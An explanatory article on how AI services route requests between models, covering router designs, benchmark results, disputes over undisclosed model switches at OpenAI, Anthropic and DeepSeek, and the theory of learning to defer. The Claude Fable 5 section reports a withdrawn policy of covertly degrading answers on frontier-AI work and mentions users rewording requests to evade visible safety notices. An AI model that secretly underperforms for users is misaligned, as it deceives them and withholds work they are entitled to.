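# Accountability and disclosure when an AI system silently routes between different models

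## How AI services choose a model for each request

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. Companies that offer these models usually run several, which differ in ability, speed and price, and many services put more than one behind a single product name. In these routed systems, a component called a router decides which model handles each request, and the user may never learn which one answered. That information can matter to the user and to anyone who tests the service, vouches for its safety or has to answer for its mistakes. Who needs it, and in what form, depends on where the routing choices are made.

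### One request, several choices

A nurse asking a chat service about a drug interaction can first pick a model from a menu or keep the default. The model that a user selects, or that a software developer names in a program, is the requested model. The serving model is the one that produces the answer, and several decisions can come between the user's or developer's choice and the selection of the serving model.

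The service first matches the name in the model menu to a particular version. In ChatGPT, "Latest" now leads to GPT-6.2 for users who have the new menu, while the older menu offers GPT-6 instead, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The service may also check whether it needs to generate a new answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe Fast answers, a feature added in April 2026 that responds to common factual questions when the system has a high-confidence answer ready, without using the user's past chats. A safety classifier, an automated check for risky requests or answers, may send the message to another model. Otherwise, a router estimates whether a fast model is enough or the question needs a slower one. A smaller model may take over if the user has reached the daily limit, and the service may try a different model if the chosen one is overloaded.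 The answer then appears in the same window under the same product name.

The order of these steps varies, and few services have all of them. After the first step, the provider (the company that runs the models or the router) makes the choices. A deployer, such as a hospital that builds its own assistant on top of such a service, can add its own router. Requests then pass through two routers, and neither company sees the whole path. Routing is silent when nobody tells the person relying on the answer, at the time it matters, that a different model produced it.

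### Kinds of routing

A predictive router uses the request to predict which model will do well enough, before any model has answered. One simple method finds the past requests most similar to the new one and chooses a model based on which models answered those correctly. The service pays for only one model's answer, but the prediction depends on the request alone, and even short questions can be hard.

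In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the request to a stronger model if the answer fails a test, such as a minimum confidence score. A cascade has more information to decide with than a predictive router does, but when it passes a request on, the service pays for both models and the user waits for both. The rule for passing a request on is an instance of deferral, in which a system leaves a decision to another decision-maker, and it has its own mathematical theory.

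In fallback, the service sends a request to a second model because the first declined, failed or was unavailable, without judging the request's difficulty. ChatGPT does this when users reach their usage limits. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini as the fallback for users who exhaust their allowance of GPT-5.3 Instant. It said the model would not appear in the menu because it was a fallback, so users could receive answers from a model they could not select. On the $200-a-month plan, ChatGPT also switches automatically from GPT-6 Pro to the older GPT-5.6 once users reach the weekly limit.

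An alias is a model name whose underlying version the provider can change. Examples include "latest" and "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", which OpenAI offered to developers using its API (application programming interface). Whatever a request contains, the alias sends it to the current version until the provider points the name at another. Retiring a model can also move users to a different version. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

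A user who notices that the answers have changed may wrongly blame the router. Another possible cause is substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it advertised or billed for. For example, a reseller might charge for a large open model but run a small one. Routing doesn't necessarily break a promise, since a product name can cover several models and the published terms can say so. Whether a switch is substitution depends on what the provider told the customer and what it charged for.

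A provider can also lower a model's numerical precision. A model consists of billions of numbers, and the provider can store each one in 16 bits or round it to 8 or 4, which saves memory and often time. The rounded copy has the same name and training, but some of its answers will differ from the original's. A provider that runs only the rounded copy does not choose between models for each request.

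The provider can also change a model or its settings for everyone without changing the model's name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings and, by mistake, at a third called Extended. OpenAI explained the change in a *Model Release Notes* entry dated 4 February, when it restored Extended to its earlier level. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it. The model they requested was still the one that answered, so a record of model names alone would not have revealed the change.

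### What routing saves

The case for routing is mostly about money, and invented prices are enough to show it. Let an answer from the strong model cost 10 cents and one from the weak model 1 cent. If the router sends a share *p* of requests to the weak model, the average cost in cents is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10.

If the router sends 70% of requests to the weak model (*p* = 0.7), the average cost per request is 0.7 + 3.0 = 3.7 cents instead of 10. On a million requests a day, the bill falls from $100,000 to $37,000. A cascade that settled the same 70% with the weak model would cost slightly more, because it runs the weak model on every request and then the strong model on the remaining 30%. That comes to 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents per request, plus the cost of checking the answers.

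Routers that send the same share of requests to the weak model save the same amount of money, but the quality of the service depends on which requests they send. Suppose the strong model answers 90% of requests correctly and the weak one 80%. If a router sent a random 70% of requests to the weak model, the service's accuracy would fall to 83%. A perfect router would send the same share but choose only requests that the weak model gets right, so the service would lose no accuracy. Nobody could tell from the provider's accounts which of the two routers it uses.

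Pricing determines who gains when a router sends a request to a cheaper model. A customer who pays for each answer at the serving model's rate shares in the saving, but under a flat monthly fee the provider keeps it. Subscribers therefore have reason to wonder whether the provider is routing their requests to save itself money. A router can also raise costs. If every request from free users previously went to the weak model, a router that sends one in ten to the strong model raises the average cost per request from 1 cent to 1.9 cents.

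### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

Both effects are relevant to the best-known router so far, which came to ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) said users would no longer need to pick the right model for a task. The *GPT-5 system card*, which reported OpenAI's evaluations at release, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes longer and costs more. The router used four signals: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools such as web search, and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train it on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The router therefore learned partly from what users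 liked, which was not necessarily what was correct. The listed signals do not include cost, although smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a limit.

The routing did not apply to developers, who got direct access to the reasoning model through the API. "GPT-5" therefore referred to a single model in the API but a routed system in ChatGPT.

GPT-5's launch went badly. In *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model, and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the router, because OpenAI had removed popular older models, especially GPT-4o, at the same time. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that outsiders cannot know whether GPT-4 also used routing, because OpenAI's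 models are closed to inspection.

On 12 August OpenAI restored manual choice, with the options Auto, Fast and Thinking, and put GPT-4o back in the menu for paying users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised to display the model in use, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The display was discreet: users could see which model had written an answer by moving the pointer over the Regenerate button, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* noted. This was a per-answer disclosure, which names the model that produced a particular answer, whereas a help page explaining that switching happens is only a policy disclosure. Other cues were less dependable. In 2026 OpenAI advised that when its fast model passed a request to the reasoning model, ChatGPT might not show the usual trace of the reasoning if the reasoning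 was brief.

Altman's figures suggest that the router did not simply push people towards cheaper models. In a post quoted on 10 August by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that the share among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had risen from 7% to 24%. These are shares of users, so they do not show what share of requests went to a reasoning model. They also date from the first days after the launch, when people were trying out a new product, and Plus subscribers could select the reasoning model by hand. Still, hardly anyone on the free plan used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5, and a router may be the only way to get one to people who never open the menu.

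Four months later, on 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for most of its users, those on the Free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription. It made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, though they could still select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said in its notice that the change was meant to maximize choice. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an article in The Decoder, relays WIRED's reporting, based on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the router reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds its own inference that sending more requests to expensive models cost OpenAI money. Both explanations are compatible with OpenAI's statement to WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience.

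Paying subscribers kept the router longer. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took over both quick replies and long reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers in August 2026. On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning on those two plans, and asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on them. The Business plan still has a setting for automatic extra thinking. Elsewhere, ChatGPT still uses aliases, fallbacks at usage limits and switching for safety.

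### Whether routers beat a single model

Researchers had been building routers for some years before GPT-5. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) runs models in a cascade from small to large. RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) trains a router on preference data, which are records of which of two answers a judge preferred. Researchers then proposed many more designs and tested them on different models and questions.

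*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine published routing methods and one commercial router on a common test. The baseline was the simplest policy, which sends every question to the model with the highest average score. The upper limit was an "oracle", which uses the results, known in advance, to pick a model that answered each question correctly.

The first half of the test used twenty small models of similar size, so that routing could improve results only by exploiting their different strengths. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) compares the average scores from *LLMRouterBench*. Choosing a model at random gave 48.8% correct answers, the best single model 68.0% and the best router 71.9%. One router scored 61.3%, below the best single model. The oracle, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one, reached 91.6%. Probably no router could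 close the whole gap between 71.9% and 91.6%, because one of twenty models will sometimes be right by luck.

The second half used thirteen leading models with very different prices, of which GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. That saving is about half the 63% in the invented example, which put no condition on quality. Several methods, including FrugalGPT, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. It chose from its own list of models, which the researchers could not change, so the figure reflects the list as well as the router. The benchmark did not cover very long documents, specialised fields or ChatGPT's router.

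The leading routing methods scored so similarly that Li and colleagues suspect they all learned roughly the same thing, which is to tell broad subjects such as mathematics and programming apart. A rule that assigned each dataset to its best model would have scored 73.1%, barely more than the best router. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) also reports closely matched scores. On one benchmark, the simple method of looking up similar past questions scored 0.768 for ranking correct models above incorrect ones, and eleven other routers scored between 0.762 and 0.772.

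Routers did worst on questions that few models could answer, where the choice of model matters most. In the test with small models, Li and colleagues counted 410 questions, about 12% of the total, that at most three of the twenty models could answer. The best router got 24.6% of them right. A person who relies on a single answer to a hard question therefore has little reason to assume that the router chose the best model for it.

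## What counts as silent routing: four disputes from 2025 and 2026

People who complain of silent routing can mean quite different things. Perhaps the provider never announced that it switches models, or announced it but left the switched answers unmarked. Perhaps it marks them without saying why it switched, or explains everything and still gives the user no way to decline. These complaints call for different remedies, so it helps to ask four questions about any case:

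- Did the provider publish the policy?
- Did the answer itself show the switch?
- Did the provider give the reason?
- Could the user refuse?

Whether routing is silent depends mainly on whether the answer shows the switch, since a published policy alone doesn't tell users which of their answers were rerouted. Giving a reason for the switch lets users judge whether a safety classifier has misread an innocent request. The option to refuse the switch matters to anyone who would rather have no answer than one from a weaker model, such as a programmer who is about to build on that answer.

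When a provider switches models for safety, the user can refuse the switch only in a narrow sense. A company that considers a request too dangerous for its strongest model will not let the user insist on that model. It can still let the user choose between the substitute's answer and no answer.

### ChatGPT and emotional conversations, September 2025

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-5 found that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could temporarily switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle them with extra care. The router judged each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the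 user asked.

OpenAI faced lawsuits in the United States alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in a teenager's suicide, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* presents the router as a way to prevent such responses. OpenAI had also outlined the policy in an earlier blog post, which said that a separate model would answer users in acute distress. But "sensitive and emotional topics" covers many more conversations, and heise found it unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

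Disclosure was weakest for individual answers. A user who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask about it, and because the router judged each message separately, a careful user would have had to ask after every answer. The question was itself a new message, which the router could send to a different model from the one that had written the previous answer, and Turley did not say which of the two ChatGPT would name. He also did not mention the label that, since August, had appeared when users moved the pointer over the Regenerate button. Nield reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that it was not particularly clear when the switches happened, and that users could not turn them off.

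Many of the angriest users were paying subscribers, one of whom said the model picker was now "basically UI theater". Some were probably angry because the router took them off GPT-4o in the emotional conversations they wanted it for. They had missed its warmth after GPT-5 launched and had pressed OpenAI to bring it back.

One argument for discretion, which Turley did not make, is that someone who has just confided in a chat service about self-harm might take a banner announcing a change of model as a rebuff. That would justify a quiet label, or one that users could find later in the conversation's history. But it is a poor reason for making users ask about the change, and it hardly applies to the legally sensitive topics that, according to Nield, also triggered the switch.

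### Codex and cybersecurity, February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which writes, runs and tests programs with little supervision, sometimes for hours. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a new model for it, GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says that OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the model can automate a cyberattack from start to finish, but is taking precautions anyway, including routing some requests with elevated cyber risk to the older GPT-5.2.

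The announcement contains that statement today, but OpenAI may have added it after the launch. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a companion post OpenAI published the same day, warned that the company's automated monitors might affect developers doing security work but did not mention a second model. A developer who read only that post could have expected some friction, but not a switch to a different model.

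On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different to work with. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found, in a log few users would think to open, that the service's response named GPT-5.2 as the model. They posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A later commenter in the thread reported that the rerouting came back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

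OpenAI acknowledged that notices were missing. In a thread on its developer forum, also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted the company as saying that people who had lost access to the model could regain it by verifying their identity, and that it planned to notify users in every version of Codex when these checks had rerouted them. Until then, OpenAI was rerouting some people without telling them. Its two launch posts give no figure for how many users the classifier flagged by mistake.

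By April the product showed a notice. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for Codex users, describes this notice and the model name in the logs. One banner that Vaughan quotes told users that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity risk and that responses might take longer. That wording alone prepares users for a delay, but the change of model mattered more. Vaughan also lists ordinary work that set off the classifier, including login code, security tests and, in one report from April, routine changes to a user interface. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account, even harmless ones, to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed.

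Users could not decline the switch, but they could report a mistake or apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified people fuller use of the models for security work. For the API, which did not offer the model at launch, OpenAI said it would instead suspend access and return an error if it detected enough suspicious activity. This would interrupt users' work, but they could not mistake the error for an answer from the requested model.

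OpenAI's published scores give some idea of how much users lost when they were rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the scores were 77.3% and 62.2%. A user might therefore notice no difference on some tasks and a large one on others. The safety gain was also partial, since GPT-5.2 still solved 67.7% of a set of hacking exercises, compared with 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

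### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a visible fallback for some requests and a hidden restriction on others. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but with additional safety classifiers. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said these would flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and Anthropic would tell the user every time.

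Anthropic set these classifiers broadly, so that most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the two models, adds that the API blocked such requests by default and returned a reason, and that developers could decide whether to set up a fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback was automatic and users could not change the setting.

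The launch post did not mention a restriction on help with developing frontier models, the most advanced large language models. Anthropic disclosed this one only in the system card, which ran to 319 pages. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that spread a model's training over many machines. Users would not see it. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, and it named three methods:

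- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but in the current system card it still describes the first version as a modification of Claude's capabilities at runtime.

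Weakening a model in this way is not routing, because the model that answers is the one the user requested, and a label reading "Fable 5" would have been accurate. But the effect on the user is similar to that of silent routing to a weaker model, because the provider has made the answer worse and nothing on the screen shows it. In one respect the user is worse off. People can look up a smaller model's strengths and weaknesses, but an engineer who got a poor answer from a deliberately weakened Fable 5 could not tell whether the problem was hard, the request was unclear or Anthropic had intervened, and might spend days investigating the wrong cause.

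Anthropic had to justify both the restriction and the secrecy. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping those most willing to break those terms.

After the protests began, Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and that making one robust enough to withstand this takes time. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and expect very few false positives, which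 are innocent requests that a classifier flags by mistake.

This is an advantage, since a narrower safeguard affects fewer people. But researchers who don't know that a classifier has intervened can't report its remaining mistakes, so the provider loses complaints that would help it measure how often the classifier is wrong.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported for Fortune that critics objected to different parts of the policy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on openly released models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought the policy lent weight to the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction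 itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, warned that such limits would hold back the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

A notice addresses the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's or Neyshabur's objections. Willison, too, welcomed the later change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the restriction but condemned how Anthropic had applied it. He thought the company had legitimate reasons, partly competitive ones, to stop others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was not telling the user.

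Anthropic reversed course within two days. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for refusing them. This change replaced the hidden weakening with ordinary routing and a notice. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists frontier development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The page doesn't give the rates, so readers can't use it to compare the visible safeguard with the hidden one.

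### DeepSeek's withdrawn plan, September 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, announced its switch in advance. On 10 September 2026, it released a model named V4.1 Flash and said it was phasing out V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) said that from noon Beijing time on 14 September, it would send every API request for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's prices, until V4.1 Pro was ready.

DeepSeek withdrew the plan. Its *Change Log* (2026) now states in the entry for the release that, in response to user demand, V4 Pro will remain available after 14 September with the same billing. Entries up to 13 November announce no further change. Reports such as TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) describe the plan as first announced. DeepSeek does temporarily redirect the names of two retired models, V4 Flash and V4 Flash Vision Exp, to V4.1 Flash.

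DeepSeek's plan to route V4 Pro requests to Flash would not have been substitution, because DeepSeek had disclosed it in advance and would have billed customers for the model they received. Customers still objected, even though they would have paid less. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) estimates that Flash cost roughly a third as much as V4 Pro for output and less than a quarter as much for input.

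DeepSeek also gave its reason in an email to API users, which lionkor (2026) posted on Hacker News as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. The company said V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro in performance, cost, speed and completion time. It invited customers to report any problems they found when comparing the two.

The scores in DeepSeek's change log mostly support the claim about performance. V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 87.9 for V4 Pro, and 65.4 against 61.5 on NL2Repo, another programming test. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, V4 Pro scored 42.7 without tools, while V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. A customer whose work resembled the exam more than the programming tests might have received worse answers from the newer model.

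Even a better model can cause trouble for people who have tested the old one. The AI Downside reports that one developer had checked a workflow on V4 Pro and objected to testing it on V4.1 Flash with real customers. Another, who runs education software, said that each new model follows safety instructions a little differently and so requires a new content review. Four days is a short time for such work. The AI Downside concedes that redirecting requests is gentler than the usual way of retiring a model, in which calls to the old name fail. But redirecting is riskier for customers who miss the email, because they may not notice the change, whereas failed calls would get their attention.

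DeepSeek had already changed what the name "deepseek-v4-pro" pointed to once, on 13 August, from a preview version of V4 Pro to the finished one. Providers commonly update an alias this way. Pointing the same name at Flash would have been a bigger change, because customers had chosen between Pro and Flash when they wrote their programs.

DeepSeek sent its notice to its own customers. A pupil using a homework assistant built on V4 Pro would learn of the swap only if the assistant's developer passed the news on, so the routing could have been silent for that pupil despite everything DeepSeek published. Individual customers could not keep V4 Pro under the plan, although together they persuaded the company to drop the plan.

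### The cases compared

Fable 5 has two rows in the table because Anthropic disclosed its safeguards in very different ways. The DeepSeek row describes the plan that the company withdrew.

| Case | Did the provider publish the policy? | Did the answer show the switch? | Did the provider give the reason? | Could the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, emotional topics | In outline beforehand, more fully after complaints | Not clearly; ChatGPT would name the model if asked | In general terms | No |
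| Codex, cyber risk | Yes, though perhaps not fully at launch | Not everywhere at first; the logs named the model | In general terms | No, but verified users could seek an exemption |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology | Yes, in the launch post | Yes | Yes | In the API, but not in every interface |
| Fable 5, frontier development, first version | Only in the system card | No; the same model answered, weakened | Only for the policy as a whole | No |
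| DeepSeek V4 Pro, planned | Yes, four days ahead | DeepSeek announced no notice on answers | Yes | No |

### What users see in late 2026

OpenAI now warns users of ChatGPT and Codex that some requests about cybersecurity or biology go through an extra automated check. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the check can delay a response, which continues afterwards if the service can provide it safely; otherwise, the user may not see the content. OpenAI adds that a notice of the check does not by itself mean that it has found a violation of its rules. The notice explains a delay or a missing answer, but it doesn't identify the model that wrote an answer the user did receive.

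In the API, OpenAI still responds to suspected cyber misuse by suspending access to the models concerned and returning an error. If a developer has not given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organisation because of one user's requests.

Claude's notices are more specific. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, Claude reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the response naming the model that answered. Flagged cybersecurity requests currently go to Opus 4.8, and biology and chemistry requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notice and label for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which have their own fallbacks. Claude blocks attempts to extract those two models' reasoning, with no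 fallback.

Even a clear notice can confuse the user. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and remembered details from earlier chats, so a passage in an attached document can trigger a switch even when the user's own words would not. The switch also lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes the model back in the picker, whereas ChatGPT's 2025 safety router chose a model for each message. Changing back may trigger the classifier again if the flagged request is still in the conversation, and Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

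Users can turn the fallback off with the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default and appears under Capabilities in Claude's settings. With it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can rewrite the message or send it to a less capable model by hand. Turning the fallback off does not get the flagged request answered by Fable 5.

Where Anthropic charges by use, it bills for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those about biology and frontier development, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A user who accepts the fallback pays for the substitute model's answer at that model's rate.

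Anthropic's setting for turning off automatic fallback works in its own products, including the web and mobile apps and Claude Code, its coding agent. The API doesn't fall back to another model unless the developer sets that up, and a blocked request returns a stop reason instead of an answer. If a hospital sets up fallback for its own assistant, the API's response records the change of model, but a nurse using the assistant can't see this unless the hospital displays it.

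## Learning to defer: when a system should hand a decision on

Deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model is a recent version of an older problem. A machine that reads X-rays or screens loan applications can label every case itself or leave some to a person, and its designers need a rule for which cases to hand over. Researchers developed the theory of deferral mostly with human experts in mind, but it applies equally to a router that chooses between models.

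### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow studied the simplest version in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine can either label a character or reject it. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and every rejection costs a fixed amount *c*. If the machine's best guess is right with probability *p*, labelling costs 1 − *p* on average, while rejecting costs *c*. The machine should therefore reject the character when

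1 − *p* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.1, the machine labels only the characters for which its confidence is at least 90%, and with *c* = 0.3 the threshold drops to 70%. The rule works only if the machine's confidence is accurate. At *c* = 0.1, a machine that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will label characters it should reject.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) points out that this approach assumes the same penalty for every rejection. That would be reasonable if the person who receives the rejected cases never made mistakes and each case cost the same to handle. In practice, that person does make mistakes, and makes more of them on some kinds of case than on others.

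### An expert who makes mistakes and charges a fee

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call the more realistic problem "learning to defer". They imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but often misses the kind without pigment. Chow's rule would pass doubtful cases of this kind to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own confidence would suggest.

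The expert in this theory can be a person or another model, and may have information that the first model lacks, such as the results of extra tests. The designers can observe the expert's answers but can't change how the expert reaches them.

Mozannar and Sontag describe the system with two functions. A predictor *h* gives a label *h*(*x*) to each case *x*. A rejector *r* decides who answers: the predictor if *r*(*x*) = 0, the expert if *r*(*x*) = 1. Let *y* be the right answer, *m* the expert's answer and *c*(*x*) the fee for consulting the expert. One loss then covers the pair:

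*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*(*x*)) ].

E is the average over all cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss on each case is the predictor's mistake if the predictor answered, or the expert's mistake plus the fee if the expert answered. Madras and colleagues measured mistakes by the probability given to the right answer instead of counting them, but their loss has the same structure. They also proved that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to rejection at a constant cost, as in Chow's rule.

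The best rule follows from minimising the loss one case at a time. If the predictor answers, the best it can do is choose the most likely label, which is right with probability *p*, so the expected loss is 1 − *p*. If the expert is right with probability *q*, deferring has an expected loss of 1 − *q* + *c*. The system should defer when

1 − *q* + *c* < 1 − *p*, or equivalently *q* − *p* > *c*.

The system should defer when the expert's advantage in accuracy is greater than the fee for consulting the expert. The fee can represent money, delay or the expert's time, but it has to be in the same units as mistakes. A fee of 0.05 means that 20 consultations are as bad as one wrong answer.

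| Model is right | Expert is right | Fee | Loss if the model answers | Loss if it defers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Defer |
| 80% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Answer |
| 55% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Answer |
| 95% | 99% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Defer |

The top two rows differ only in the fee, and the decision changes once the fee passes 0.10. Chow's rule with a constant cost of 0.2 would get both bottom rows wrong. It would reject the case where the model is 55% sure, even though the expert is worse, and keep the case where the model is 95% sure, even though the expert is better and the fee is low.

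### Training the predictor and the rejector together

Nobody knows *p* and *q* in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's. One approach is to train the predictor by itself, train a second model to estimate when the expert is right, and give each case to the predictor or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right.

Mozannar and Sontag show how training the predictor separately from the rejector can fail when the predictor is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert labels the larger one perfectly. The predictor can only separate labels with a straight line. If it is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably separates the labels in neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, the larger group can go to the expert, and the line only has to separate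 the labels in the smaller group. The predictor that works best with the rejector may therefore do badly when tested alone.

Joint training is technically difficult because the loss counts mistakes. Training adjusts a model's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. A slight adjustment usually changes none of the model's decisions, so the count stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that changes with small adjustments to the weights.

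The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag propose treats "defer" as one more label. The model scores every ordinary label and the option to defer, and a standard formula converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If *s*(*y*) is the share of the right label and *s*(defer) the share of deferring, the surrogate loss for one case is

−log *s*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *s*(defer).

The first term falls as the right label's share grows. The second falls as the share of deferring grows, but it applies only to cases the expert got right. Minimising the average gives each label a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + *q*, and gives deferring a share of *q*/(1 + *q*). Deferring therefore has the largest share when *q* is greater than *p*, and deferring in those cases is the best rule when there is no fee. For a model that is right 80% of the time and an expert who is right 90%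 of the time, the shares are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers.

A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is, but consistency assumes that the model can represent any pattern and has unlimited data. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved bounds that also apply to the limited families of models that people actually train. For one common surrogate, in the simplest case, the bound on the excess true loss is proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The bound also grows with the number of experts, which weakens the guarantee.

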